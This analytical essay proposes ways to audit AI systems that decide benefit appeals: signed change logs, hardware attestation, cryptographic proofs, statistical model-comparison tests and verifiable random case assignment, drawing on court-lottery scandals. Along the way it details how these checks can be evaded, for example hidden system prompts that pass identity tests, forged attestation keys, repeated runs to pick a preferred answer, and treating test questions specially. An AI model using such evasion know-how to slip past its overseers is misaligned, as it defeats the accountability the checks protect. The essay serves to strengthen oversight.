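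Hashing alone does not hide a short secret such as a threshold, because anyone could hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The agency should add a long random string before hashing, and later reveal the string with the number. It should also give the text to the audit office before making the entry. Otherwise it could claim to have lost an embarrassing prompt, and nobody could check.

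Deadlines matter because some operators never publish the text. Cloudflare keeps a log for Meta, WhatsApp's owner, as part of the system that runs WhatsApp's AI features. NCC Group's *Meta Whatsapp Message Summarization Service* (2025), a security review, reports that the log includes hashes of the prompts given to the language model. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that outsiders can audit the program files, but the models and system prompts behind those hashes are private. An outsider could therefore learn that Meta had changed a prompt but could not read the new one. That may be acceptable for summarising messages, but for benefits, the audit office and the tribunal should see every text immediately, and the public should see it after perhaps 90 days unless the board gives reasons for a longer delay.

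Claimants' papers don't belong in a public log. *VCT* (2026), a system for proving what a language model said in a conversation, rejects the ordinary public log because conversations contain private information. Entries in a public log also can't be deleted. The agency should log only a hash of each letter combined with a random string, and print the string on the letter. The claimant can then prove that her letter is genuine, but a stranger learns nothing from the hash. If the agency later has to delete her file, it also deletes its copy of the string.

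### False entries and changes nobody declared

A tamper-evident log can still contain entries that were false when they were written. A manager could describe the line about back injuries as "clearer wording" and attach test results from a sample that contained no back injuries. *AIBoMGen* (2026) notes that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of documentation that a model's makers write by hand, and its system generates signed records during training instead. The agency can also generate part of each entry automatically. Its software should calculate the hashes from the files and copy in the test results, and the audit office should choose the test cases.

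Software can't write an honest reason for a change, so the board should reject phrases such as "performance improvements" and insist on the legal basis. The forecast of grants that comes with each proposal should also cover the groups the change mentions, so that auditors can compare it with the actual results. If an entry predicts no effect and grants for back injuries then fall by a fifth, the manager who signed it has to explain the difference. The manager might still have made an honest mistake, but can no longer deny having proposed the change.

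Some steering doesn't involve changing a file. If a manager tells officers in a meeting to be tougher, there is nothing to hash, so the log would show no change to the system even though the results shifted.

Old versions can also create risks. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, another security review of the WhatsApp system, noted that entries in the system's log never expired. If an entry counts as permanent approval, an operator might reinstall a superseded version and cite its entry as valid approval. Old instructions can also return by accident, as Grok's apparently did. The installation lock should accept only the newest approved version, or an older one that the tribunal president has formally restored.

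The most serious weakness is that a log records what the operator declared, which may differ from what ran. The agency could log a threshold of 60, collect every signature, and run the system at 65. Each letter would still carry the identifier of the approved version, and each proof would still succeed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the links between cryptography and AI, makes the same point that permanent records of AI answers do little to establish that the answers are trustworthy. Commercial services have the same gap. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the company's safety report.

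Receipts might expose a careless operator. If the warehouse worker's letter showed a score of 63 and the log showed a threshold of 60, her refusal would contradict the record. But an agency willing to run a false threshold could also print a false score. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes combining the log with signed evidence from protected hardware, so that the machine itself reports hashes of the model, the settings and the code it is running.

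## Checking that the running system is the approved one

Gambling and election regulators have been checking for decades whether machines run the software they approved.

### Slot machines and voting machines

A casino can profit from secretly changing its own machines, so Nevada requires manufacturers to submit each game program to its Gaming Control Board, whose laboratory tests it and keeps a copy. Inspectors visit casinos without warning and compare the program in a machine with the approved one. They also check machines after very large jackpots. Seals show whether anyone has opened a machine between visits.

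In 1989 Nevada investigators found that American Coin had programmed some of its hundreds of gambling machines in the state to withhold top jackpots. Players couldn't have distinguished the rigging from bad luck.

A few years later, one of the regulator's own technicians, Ron Harris, altered the device that the Board's inspectors plugged into slot machines so that it installed hidden code during inspections. An accomplice could then trigger a payout by inserting coins in a certain pattern. Harris was exposed only in 1995, through a separate keno fraud in Atlantic City. The benefits agency's audit office therefore needs a reference copy of its own checking tools, held by someone outside the office.

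For US voting machines, a federally accredited laboratory compiles the approved software itself, and officials can compare hashes of the installed files with the laboratory's. These checks work only if somebody carries them out. In 2003, an audit in California found software without state certification in all 17 counties that used machines from Diebold, a large manufacturer.

The checking program can also fail. In 2020 a Texas examiner, Brian Mechler, reported that a script from another manufacturer, ES&S, could show a match when it should have shown a failure, and that ES&S staff had been running the check for counties. Officials cannot rely on a machine's own records either. Princeton researchers showed in 2006 that malicious software on a Diebold machine could change votes and then alter the machine's logs and counters to agree with the changed votes.

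Inspections are more likely to catch a temporary change if the agency can't predict their dates. Suppose someone at the benefits agency runs an unapproved threshold for 5 of the year's 260 working days. If the audit office inspects on 26 days chosen at random, it has about a 41% chance of catching this. If the agency knows the dates in advance, the chance falls to zero, because that person can run the approved threshold on those days.

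### Compiling the program twice

Matching hashes show that the installed file is the approved file, but not that it does what reviewers think it does. Reviewers read source code, which a computer then compiles into the file that runs. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds sent customers an update containing a back door, because intruders had tampered with the compiling stage. The company's source code looked clean, and its signature on the update was genuine.

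A reproducible build lets reviewers check that a file was compiled from the approved source code, because anyone who compiles the same code with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The standards board and the audit office could each compile the agency's routing and threshold software on their own computers, and the installation lock would accept a file only if its hash matched both of theirs. Programmers first have to remove small differences between builds, such as the date and time that many compilers write into the file.

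Nobody can in practice verify a large language model by repeating its training, because that would cost too much and would rarely give identical numbers. The auditor can confirm that the agency runs the approved model file, but that file may already contain a hidden objective.

### Remote attestation, step by step

Attestation replaces the inspector's visit with signed evidence from the machine's own processor. It relies on a protected area of the processor that isolates a program even from the computer's operating system. A check of the benefits agency's system would have four steps:

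1. As the program starts, the processor hashes the software and settings that it loads and combines the results into one code, the measurement.
2. The audit office sends a new random number, so the agency can't reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a secret key. A certificate from the manufacturer vouches for that key.
4. The audit office checks the certificate, the signature and the number. It then compares the measurement with the one in the newest approved log entry.

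*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this method for software that helps assess grant applications. A successful check is evidence that the machine started with the approved software, but if the agency's program reads its threshold from a database after starting, changing the threshold from 60 to 65 doesn't change the measurement. The measured files must therefore include the system prompt, the threshold, the routing rules and a hash of the library, and the program must not load anything else. Changing any of these would then require a restart, which would produce a new measurement.

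The agency could also keep one clean machine for the auditors and decide appeals on another. To prevent this, the approved program can create a signing key that never leaves the protected area, and the report can include evidence that the key belongs to that program. The program would sign each decision record with the key, so a record without a valid signature must have come from somewhere else.

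Apple already runs attestation on a large scale in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its phones. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) describes how the phone checks a server's attestation and confirms that its software appears in a public log before releasing the key to the user's request. A server running unlogged software therefore can't read the request. Apple also designed the system so that nobody can direct a chosen user's requests to a chosen server, a protection that would be useful against steering aimed at a named party. Outsiders can run the published software in a research environment, and users can review the log entries on their own devices, according to *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026).

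In June 2026 Apple announced that it would extend the system to Google's data centres while continuing to decide which software is approved. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that smaller companies, including Tinfoil and NEAR AI, also sell attested AI services. An agency could therefore buy this protection instead of building it.

### What attestation asks people to trust

The audit office has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could vouch for a false key. It also has to trust the manufacturer's built-in software, which has had security flaws, so the office should reject reports from machines that lack the latest fixes. Attackers have also worked out secrets inside protected areas by measuring how long operations take or how a program uses memory.

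Physical access is a bigger worry here. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to tap the connection between processor and memory and extract signing keys from Intel and AMD servers. Someone with such a key can sign a report that a piece of software ran when it didn't. Chipmakers generally treat such attacks as outside what their products protect against, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that customers must trust the cloud company to guard the hardware.

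That trade-off is reasonable for a hospital that rents computers and fears hackers, but in covert steering the suspected operator may own the building where the computers are kept. The benefits agency's system should therefore run in a data centre that its staff can't enter, and the audit office should accept reports only from machines it has registered. Otherwise, someone could forge a report using a key stolen from any similar machine.

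Attestation also identifies software without judging it. If the board approved a prompt with a biased sentence, every report would come back clean.

### What cryptographic proofs cost today

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, without anyone having to trust the hardware. The operator first commits to the model by publishing a hash or a similar code. For each answer, the operator's computer then produces a proof that the committed model gives this output for this input. Anyone can check the proof without having the model.

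These proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one earlier system took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion internal numbers had processed a prompt of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove the same for twice as many tokens and a model with 32 billion internal numbers. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer, but costs only 6.4 cents.

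At that price, money is no longer the main obstacle for a caseload the size of the benefits agency's. Proofs for its 52,000 appeals would cost about $3,300 a year. Appeals with long medical reports might need 16,384 tokens each, which Solberg's system takes 398 seconds to prove. If all the appeals were that long, the proofs would cost about $14,300 a year, and a single processor could produce them in 240 days.

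The remaining obstacles are practical:

- Sable proves a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI arithmetic can give slightly different results on different runs. For one model, this version's most likely next token differed from the original's at about 14% of positions. The agency would have to use the whole-number version for real decisions, and the board would have to test and approve that version.
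- Each proof leaks a little about the model, and about 20,000 proofs could reveal a secret one. The agency would reach that number in 20 weeks. Sable therefore suits models that are already public.
- The proof covers the model, not the intake software or the officer who signs the letter.

FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, keeps the model secret and has worked on one with about 400 billion parameters. *Maverick* (2026) reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single token after a 1,024-token prompt, and that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds more. That could suit a system that gives its decision in one token, such as "grant" or "refuse", but most appeals would not fit in a prompt that short. Attestable, a start-up, reports a much faster 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. Its current limit is about 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Cryptographic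 proofs over inference*.

Most of this work aims to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, which affects what the proofs cover. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a design that also commits the operator to a hidden system prompt, so a swapped prompt would fail the check. But at its default settings, an operator could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. This hardly matters for catching a cheaper model, which changes almost everything, but an operator may need to change only one token to turn a grant into a refusal.

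An operator can also run the approved system several times and choose among its honest answers. Many language models pick words partly at random, so the same appeal can succeed on one run and fail on another. If an appeal has a 30% chance of refusal on each run, an official who runs it five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one refusal, each with a valid proof. Sable prevents this by taking the random starting number, or seed, partly from the person who requests the answer. For the agency, the tribunal could supply that number.

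### Running a sample of cases again

An auditor who holds the model and settings can check a decision more cheaply by rerunning the case with the same seed. If the audit office reran 50 of each week's 1,000 appeals, chosen at random after the decisions were made, it would have only a 5% chance of catching a single altered appeal. If someone altered one every week, the chance of catching at least one would reach 93% within a year. Rerunning every appeal would cost about as much as running the system, which is a small fraction of the cost of proofs.

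Because of small differences in arithmetic, rerunning the approved model won't always reproduce its answer word for word. *DiFR* (2025) therefore measures how far an answer departs from what the approved model would have produced with the same seed. A variant also compares compressed records of the model's internal activity. According to MATS, a research training programme, this variant could detect almost perfectly, from two tokens of output, that the model's numbers had been stored in a less precise 4-bit form.

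Rerunning is probably the best single check for the benefits agency, because it covers the prompt, library and threshold as well as the model. But the audit office must get the claimant's original papers from intake, not the agency's edited version.

### Two statistical tests from outside

Many auditors can see only the answers that a service returns. They can compare those answers with answers from a trusted copy of the approved model, but one comparison proves little because the approved model's wording also varies.

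The model equality test, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced, compares two whole collections of answers:

1. Choose a set of prompts, and collect several answers to each from the trusted copy and from the service.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token or character.
3. Calculate the average similarity within the trusted answers, plus the average within the service's answers, minus twice the average between the two groups.
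4. Shuffle all the answers, split them into two groups at random, and recalculate. Repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result at least as large as the real one, conclude that the two sources differ.

Suppose the trusted copy completes a sentence four times with "the pain is constant", and the service completes it four times with "the pain is severe". Two answers from the same source match in all 4 words, and two from different sources match in 3. The statistic is 4 + 4 − 2 × 3 = 2. There are 70 ways to split the eight answers into two labelled groups of four, and only 2 of them give a value that high. If the sources were the same, the probability of such a value would be 2/70, or about 3%, so the auditor concludes that they differ.

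If the trusted copy had written "constant" three times out of four and the service once, the statistic would be only 0.25. Almost half of the splits would give a value at least that large, so the auditor could conclude nothing.

Gao and colleagues typically had a 77% chance of detecting a changed model when they collected about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from the published versions. Each audit cost less than a dollar. An auditor without a trusted copy of the model can compare a service's current answers with its past ones.

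The rank-based uniformity test needs just one answer per prompt from the service, which makes the test harder to notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, set it out as follows:

1. Send about 100 ordinary prompts to the service once each, and collect 100 answers to each prompt from the trusted copy.
2. Score every answer by how surprising its words are to the trusted copy. The score is the average logarithm of each token's place in the copy's list of likely next tokens.
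3. For each prompt, find the share of the trusted answers that score below the service's answer, breaking ties at random. This gives a number r between 0 and 1.
4. If the two models are the same, these numbers should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sort them from smallest to largest and measure their departure from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r(i) is the i-th smallest value. With four prompts, an even spread would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the service's values are 0.15, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, ω² is about 0.02, so nothing looks wrong. If they are 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, the service is repeatedly giving answers that are unlikely under the trusted copy, and ω² is about 0.61. Chance alone produces a value above roughly 0.46 only one time in twenty, so in the second case the auditor concludes that the models differ.

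This test requires a trusted copy of the model on the auditor's own computer, so it doesn't work for a model that the vendor keeps secret. It also did little better than chance at detecting some models stored in a slightly less precise 8-bit form.

### Why a steering prompt can pass

Newer tests identify models very accurately. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure factual questions with numerical answers, at the edge of what a model knows. A model often repeats the same answer to such a question, even a wrong one, while other models give different answers. The test detected all 155 substitutions of one model for another of similar or lower price, with no false alarms in 16 controls. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted its own stored answers 1.3% of the time, while a reseller's supposed Sonnet 4.6 did so 43.8% of the time. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

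In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead record which tool a model picks when several would do the same job, such as three ways of booking a meeting. They told apart all 630 pairs of models they tried. They also ran five unchanged models with three different system prompts each. AgentProv raised an alarm in 1 of these 15 trials, the model equality test in 10 and the rank-based test in 8. A system prompt of a single space set off the equality test for three of the five models.

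Wang and colleagues count these alarms as false, which is right for their purpose. A reseller that adds a customer-service prompt still supplies the model it advertised, so an auditor shouldn't accuse it of fraud. Fang and colleagues likewise designed their method to ignore such prompts. It raised no alarms in 30 trials with altered prompts and settings, whereas the equality test raised 29. *API-TAIL* (2026), which can detect a service that sends only some requests to a cheaper model, also treats default system prompts as legitimate.

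Anyone worried about covert steering has to reverse that judgement. The audit office wants to find unapproved system prompts, so the tests with the fewest "false" alarms are the most likely to miss what it is looking for. An agency could run the approved model with a line in its system prompt that disfavours back injuries, pass Fang and colleagues' test every week, and publish the results as proof of good conduct.

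The two older tests can detect hidden prompts. Zhu and colleagues added secret prompts that told models to ignore their safety rules, and varied the share of requests that received them. Averaged across shares from 0 to 100%, their test detected the change 86 to 90% of the time, and the equality test 75 to 82%. But those prompts change a model's behaviour drastically. Replacing "full" with "limited" in a sentence about doctors' reports would probably leave answers about other subjects almost unchanged, so an auditor who asked general questions would learn little.

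The benefits agency's auditors have an advantage over a reseller's customers, because they know which system prompt the board approved. They can load it into the trusted copy, so that an approved prompt causes no alarm, and use real back-injury appeals as test prompts. They would still have to guess which subject to test. (Testing whether the decisions themselves are biased is a separate task, and a later section covers it.)

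Counting tokens is a simpler check for a hidden prompt. Many services report how many tokens they processed, and the auditor can compare that number with the length of the message sent. Wang and colleagues checked the token counts of 75 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, against the models' official formats, and the counts differed for 44% of the services. One service consistently added 25 tokens. This check would reveal an added paragraph but might not reveal one word swapped for another.

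An operator can also try to recognise the test. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a small model trained to imitate a larger one passed on the questions it had practised but failed on new ones. Auditors should therefore keep changing their questions. It is harder to counter an operator who sends only some requests to a substitute model. AgentProv no longer detected a substitute when half the requests went to the genuine model, and an agency that steered only appeals about back injuries would leave 95% of its appeals alone. When a substitute answered 5% of 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected it between 0 and 96% of the time, depending on the model and the type of request.

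### Choosing a method by level of access

A vendor that refuses to hand over its model may still agree by contract to let an auditor prepare tests in advance. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose that the auditor give each approved model a secret preference for certain words in the summary of its reasoning. The auditor can later check the summaries for those words without access to the vendor's computers. This verifies only the summary, so a different model could still have written the decision.

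| Access | Checks to use | Changes they can reveal | What can still get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: the auditor holds the model, reads every setting and registers the machines | Attestation against the log, plus reruns of randomly chosen appeals | An unapproved model, prompt, library or threshold, even for one party if the rerun includes that case | A hidden objective in the approved model, a physical attack that reruns don't expose, or pressure on officers |
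| Contractual: the vendor keeps the model but accepts duties | Attested hosting, or proofs that also commit the prompt. Failing those, the equality test on real appeals against answers from the approved version | A swapped model and many prompt changes | With statistical tests alone, a small edit or one that affects few cases |
| Public interface only | The equality test against the service's past answers, token counts, and Fang and colleagues' questions | A swapped model or a long added prompt | A one-word edit, a favour for a named party, or special treatment of test questions |

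Even the last row applies only if outsiders can send the system questions. The benefits agency decides only real appeals from real claimants, so a university or legal charity couldn't submit 200 test cases. The agency could open a separate test page, but it might run different settings there. The law should therefore give the audit office full access and let it put invented appeals into the ordinary intake queue, where the agency's staff can't tell them from the rest.

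## Assigning cases at random

An operator who leaves the approved system untouched can still steer a case by choosing who decides it. The benefits agency could send one appeal to a strict officer and another to a lenient one, and attestation would not detect it. Courts have long tried to prevent this by setting in advance which judge hears which case, and several countries now assign cases by computerised lottery. Some of these lotteries failed because insiders could interfere with them or because outsiders couldn't check them.

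### What a fixed rule protects

Germany's constitution forbids the state to remove anyone from the jurisdiction of their lawful judge, and many other European constitutions contain a similar right. This right guards against abuses described by the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. The commission warns that a court president who assigns cases freely can punish judges by overloading them or giving them only minor work, and can send politically sensitive cases to some judges and keep them away from others. The European Court of Human Rights quotes the commission's opinion in *Miracle Europe Kft v. Hungary* (2016).

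Whoever assigns cases can steer outcomes without threatening or bribing a judge. If half of the benefits agency's officers granted 60% of appeals and the other half granted 40%, random assignment would give the average claimant a 50% chance of winning. A manager who picked the officer could cut one claimant's chance to 40%, even if every officer decided honestly.

The commission also accepts fixed rules that don't involve chance, such as alphabetical order or a division by type of case. But a party who can work out whose turn comes next can time a filing to get a preferred judge. A lottery prevents this as long as nobody can predict or repeat the draw.

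*Minimum Judicial Standards IV* (2014), from the European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ), asks courts to publish how they assign cases and to record the reasons for any departure from that method. It also asks them to tell the parties who their judge will be, early enough that the parties can object. It deliberately sets no standard for outside audits.

### Hand-picked cases in Slovakia and Hungary

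In the late 1990s a Slovak company, DMD Group, was collecting a debt of about €2.9 million from another company and had received some of its shares as payment. On 30 June 1999 the president of the local court signed a one-page decree that moved the case from a colleague to himself. The same day, he ruled in private that the transfer of the shares had followed the wrong procedure and closed the case. DMD Group could not appeal and never had a chance to challenge him for bias.

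The court's president said, plausibly, that he was spreading debt cases more evenly. Between March and mid-July, the court moved 348 cases from his colleague's section to seven others, including his own. Each received between 42 and 60 cases, and his received 49, almost exactly a seventh. Slovakia's Constitutional Court accepted his explanation by two votes to one.

In *DMD GROUP, a.s. v. Slovakia* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the district court's president had complied with Slovak law but still found that the company had not been heard by a tribunal established by law. His decree dealt with this case alone, whereas the general reorganisation had named no particular case, and the judges could not verify that he had objective grounds for it. They also gave weight to how quickly and privately he had ruled. Counting cases per judge would not have revealed the problem,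 because one hand-picked case among 348 barely changes the totals, so an auditor needs a reason for each reassignment.

Hungary gave a similar power to one official, the president of the National Judicial Office, whom parliament elected. This official could move a case to a court elsewhere in the country to relieve overloaded courts. According to the government, 13 cases were transferred in 2011 and 42 in 2012. In one of them, a company called Miracle Europe sought damages from a university that had backed out of a plan to build a dormitory. The official sent the case from Budapest to Zalaegerszeg in February 2012, and the company lost there less than four months later.

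Budapest's judges had the heaviest caseload in the country, but workload figures can only show that a court should transfer some cases, not which ones. Hungary had no criteria for transferring cases until September 2012, and those it then adopted didn't cover the choice of individual cases. The Venice Commission learned that one of the transferred cases concerned alleged political corruption. It also noted that some Hungarian courts were so small that choosing the court practically meant choosing the judge.

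The government replied that the receiving court had assigned the case to a judge under its ordinary rules. The European Court of Human Rights held that this did not fix the problem, which was that an official had been free to choose the court. An appeal could not fix it either, because the choice of trial court had also determined which court heard the appeal. Hungary abolished the power from August 2013, and its Constitutional Court later found the original version unconstitutional, but neither step undid the earlier transfers.

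The benefits agency's routing rules should therefore apply only to classes of appeals defined in advance. For example, the agency could send all appeals with more than 200 pages of evidence to a specialist queue, but it could move an individual appeal only for a reason on a short published list.

### The juror in Sofia

Bulgarian courts assigned cases by computer, but this did not prevent suspicion. *Unauthorized Intervention in the Random Case Assignment Software is Possible*, by the Bulgarian legal institute BILI, reports on inspections of three courts. In two of them, including Sofia City Court, inspectors found that someone could manipulate the software without leaving a trace.

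In December 2014 the French ambassador publicly questioned how a bankruptcy case at Sofia City Court had reached its judge. BTA's *Judges Association Wants Case Allocation Software Replaced Immediately* reports that the country's largest association of judges then demanded new software. The justice minister warned that even the contract for a replacement did not guarantee that it would be reliable.

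The court was also supposed to choose jurors at random. The investigative news site Bivol found that one juror had sat in 24 of 27 cases heard by a deputy head of the court. Bivol put the odds of this happening by chance at one in a number about fifty digits long, and called it indisputable mathematical proof of manipulation. A report by the Supreme Judicial Council, which oversees the courts, confirmed that the allocation had not been random.

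The odds depend heavily on how many jurors were in the draw. Suppose each case needed two jurors, every juror in the draw had the same chance, and each draw was independent of the others. With N jurors, the chance that a particular juror sits in any one case is p = 2/N. The chance that this juror sits in at least 24 of the 27 is

P = Σ C(27, k) p^k (1 − p)^(27 − k), for k = 24 to 27

where C(27, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 27. Bivol noticed this juror because of the result, so it is fairer to ask how likely it was that any juror would reach 24. Multiplying by N gives a close estimate.

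| Jurors in the draw | Chance for one particular juror | Chance for any juror |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2 × 10^37 | 1 in 2 × 10^35 |
| 10 | 1 in 39 trillion | 1 in 4 trillion |
| 3 | 1 in 121 | 1 in 40 |

With ten or more jurors in the pool, chance is not a believable explanation. With only three, the result would be unusual but possible. A clerk who always telephoned the same few available people could also have produced it without meaning to rig the draw. The calculation therefore rules out a fair draw from a reasonable pool, but it doesn't show who interfered or why. To tell rigging from laziness, an investigator would need the list of jurors available on each date, which the court should have been required to record before each draw.

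Bulgaria later had a centralised assignment system, and an audit found serious flaws in that too. The Sofia City Prosecutor's Office (2020) announced an investigation in April after members of the Supreme Judicial Council passed on the audit results. A user with access to one court could assign cases in another. The auditors also found activity that looked like attempts to manipulate the system, but they had not received full access to the server or its firewall. Their findings show that someone could have redirected cases but do not establish that anyone did.

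### Poland's closed lottery

Poland's Ministry of Justice built its own lottery, SLPS, and has used it since January 2018 to assign cases in the ordinary courts. The ministry was part of a government that had just given itself power over the heads of courts. A civic group, the Moje Państwo Foundation, had to fight the ministry for four years to get the algorithm. Poland's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that a step-by-step description of how the system picks a judge is public information. Mazur notes in *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information* that the court did not decide whether the source code is public too. Mazur also quotes the state's audit office, which found that the system was still unfinished when the audit ended and could not yet ensure random and even allocation.

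The ministry then published 46 pages of text and diagrams. Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021) includes a review by an engineer, Jan Żankowski, who concluded that a programmer could write a working copy from those pages. But nobody outside the ministry could tell whether its computer ran the version described. Even people who had the source code could reasonably suspect that officials had altered the program or repeated a draw until it produced the judge they wanted. Żankowski also asked who controlled a setting labelled "Exclude from the draw".

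He argued that the ministry should publish the inputs, such as the list of judges and their share of cases, and take its random numbers from a public source such as the national lottery. Anyone could then recalculate a result without seeing the ministry's code.

In 2025 a new government tried to reduce the role of random assignment. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, said judges had nicknamed the system "ziobrolotek", after his predecessor Zbigniew Ziobro and a lottery game, because one person in the ministry could determine who got which case. According to 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025), he attributed the claim about this person's control to IT specialists. He also complained that the system drew all three members of a panel separately, so judges sat on several panels at once and ran between hearings. Under the new rules, the system would draw only the judge who leads the case, and the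 head of the court division would select the other two under a procedure set by the court's president.

Two judges are a majority of three, so this would have let a single official steer the outcome again. If scheduling was the problem, the courts could have formed standing panels of three and drawn a whole panel for each case. If one person in the ministry could rig the draw, opening it to outside checks would have been better than drawing fewer judges.

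Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down the change in November 2025 (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *The Minister of Justice’s Regulation amending the Regulation on the Rules of*, 2025). A 2017 statute requires a draw, and the tribunal held that a minister's regulation could not replace it. The minister had also rewritten parts of the regulation after consulting the judicial council. But the tribunal is a captured court, and in December the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it no longer qualifies as an independent and impartial tribunal (Jaraczewski and Pech, *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law*, 2026). Its argument about the statute still seems sound, and a properly appointed court might well have reached the same result.

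Another dispute over SLPS reached the EU's court. A court body in Warsaw had released a judge from cases already assigned to her, and the system drew a replacement. In *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), the Warsaw court asked whether the new judge could count as a lawful tribunal. It said the release had broken national rules and that nobody could inspect the source code of a generator built by a government minister. An adviser to the EU's court, Advocate General Spielmann, proposed in March 2026 that random assignment is acceptable if it has safeguards against interference. He criticized laws that let a court take cases away from a judge without set criteria or stated reasons.

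Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports the judgment of 15 October 2026. The court held that a panel drawn after the first judge leaves at their own request is an independent tribunal established by law, even if the judge concerned cannot challenge the reassignment. It added that the system should run on transparent rules that prevent arbitrary use and interference by unauthorised people.

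Transparent rules don't prove that a particular draw followed them, and they don't cover what happened before it. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, published before the judgment, argues that a draw held after an improper removal "launders the irregularity", because the result looks like chance. This is a good point, because an official who wants to remove a particular judge can accept any replacement and so doesn't need to control the draw. It applies less when the judge asked to leave.

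### A lottery that anyone can check

The benefits agency can let outsiders check each draw by committing itself to the inputs before anyone knows the random number. The procedure has four steps:

1. At noon, the agency closes the day's numbered list of appeals and its list of available deciders, with a reason for every absence. It publishes a hash of the two lists together, gives the lists to the audit office, and tells each claimant their number.
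2. That evening, a public source produces a random value, such as the result of the national lottery. The rules name the source and the date of the draw in advance.
3. The agency combines the hash, the random value and the number of each appeal by a published formula, and the result selects the decider.
4. The agency prints these figures on the claimant's receipt, so that a lawyer can repeat the calculation.

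The agency can publish the full list of deciders, but the list of appeals contains personal details, so the public sees only its hash.

This worked example reuses the toy rule from the change log (3 × left + 7 × right, last two digits). There are three deciders, A, B and C, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The hash of the lists is 31, the evening's lottery number is 46, and the warehouse worker's appeal is number 27.

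- Joining 31 and 46 gives 93 + 322 = 415, so the day's seed is 15.
- Joining 27 and 15 gives 81 + 105 = 186, so the appeal's number in the draw is 86.
- Dividing 86 by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so the appeal goes to C.

If the lottery number had been 45, the seed would have been 8, the appeal's number would have been 37 and the remainder 1, so the appeal would have gone to B. At noon, nobody at the agency could have known where the appeal would go. After the draw, an official who wanted it to go to B could add or remove a name to change the seed, but the altered lists would no longer match the published hash. A real draw would use SHA-256.

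*Auditable Blockchain Randomization Tool* (2019), by the São Paulo researchers Olivia Saa and Julio Stern, proposes a similar open-source lottery for choosing judges and jurors, among other uses, that anyone can audit afterwards. The random value comes from a blockchain, the kind of public ledger that records Bitcoin payments, rather than from a ministry. Someone whose computer adds entries to the ledger can sometimes discard one that would give an unwelcome result, but usually loses a payment by doing so. That loss would probably deter tampering with a benefits appeal, though perhaps not with a commercial dispute worth hundreds of millions.

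If the state runs the national lottery, it could rig the draw. To guard against this, the agency could add secret numbers from the witnesses who sign its change log to the lottery result. Each witness would publish a hash of a number on the morning of the draw and reveal the number afterward. If even one witness chose honestly at random, nobody could fix the total in advance. The audit office should hold copies of the numbers so that a witness who dislikes the result can't spoil it by withholding one.

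### Redraws, exclusions and removals

A person who can repeat a draw can influence who decides a case, even if each draw is fair and passes every check described above. Suppose an official wants an appeal to go to decider C, one of three. Each draw misses C with probability 2/3, so three draws all miss with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27. If the official can register the appeal three times and keep whichever result they prefer, the appeal reaches C with probability 19/27, or about 70%.

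Claimants can try this too, by withdrawing an appeal and filing it again. The agency should tie the draw to the decision under appeal rather than to the filing, so that if the warehouse worker refiles her appeal, it goes back to C. If the agency has to cancel a draw because of a technical fault, it should log the cancellation and the reason before the next lottery number appears.

An official can also influence the draw by changing who is listed as available. If A and B are both marked absent on the same day, C gets every appeal that day. Publishing the list at noon makes the absences visible, and auditors can check them against staff records. Random assignment helps less where only one or two deciders have the necessary expertise, because there are so few people to draw from. Wider case categories put more deciders in each draw but sacrifice some specialist knowledge.

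Taking a case away from its decider after the draw needs the strictest rule, as the cases from Slovakia and Warsaw show. The agency should allow it only for reasons such as illness or a conflict of interest, record the reason, and hold a new public draw. It should also publish how often this happens to each decider. If the agency takes five appeals a month from a lenient officer, citing "workload", and none from colleagues, both the officer and the audit office have reason to question it.

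### Three AI systems run by separate bodies

The benefits agency has only one AI system, so it cannot assign appeals at random among systems. It could do so if three separate bodies, each with its own system, decided appeals. The public lottery would send each appeal to one of them, giving each body about 333 a week. Each body should answer to a different minister, and the standards board would approve each system's model and configuration separately.

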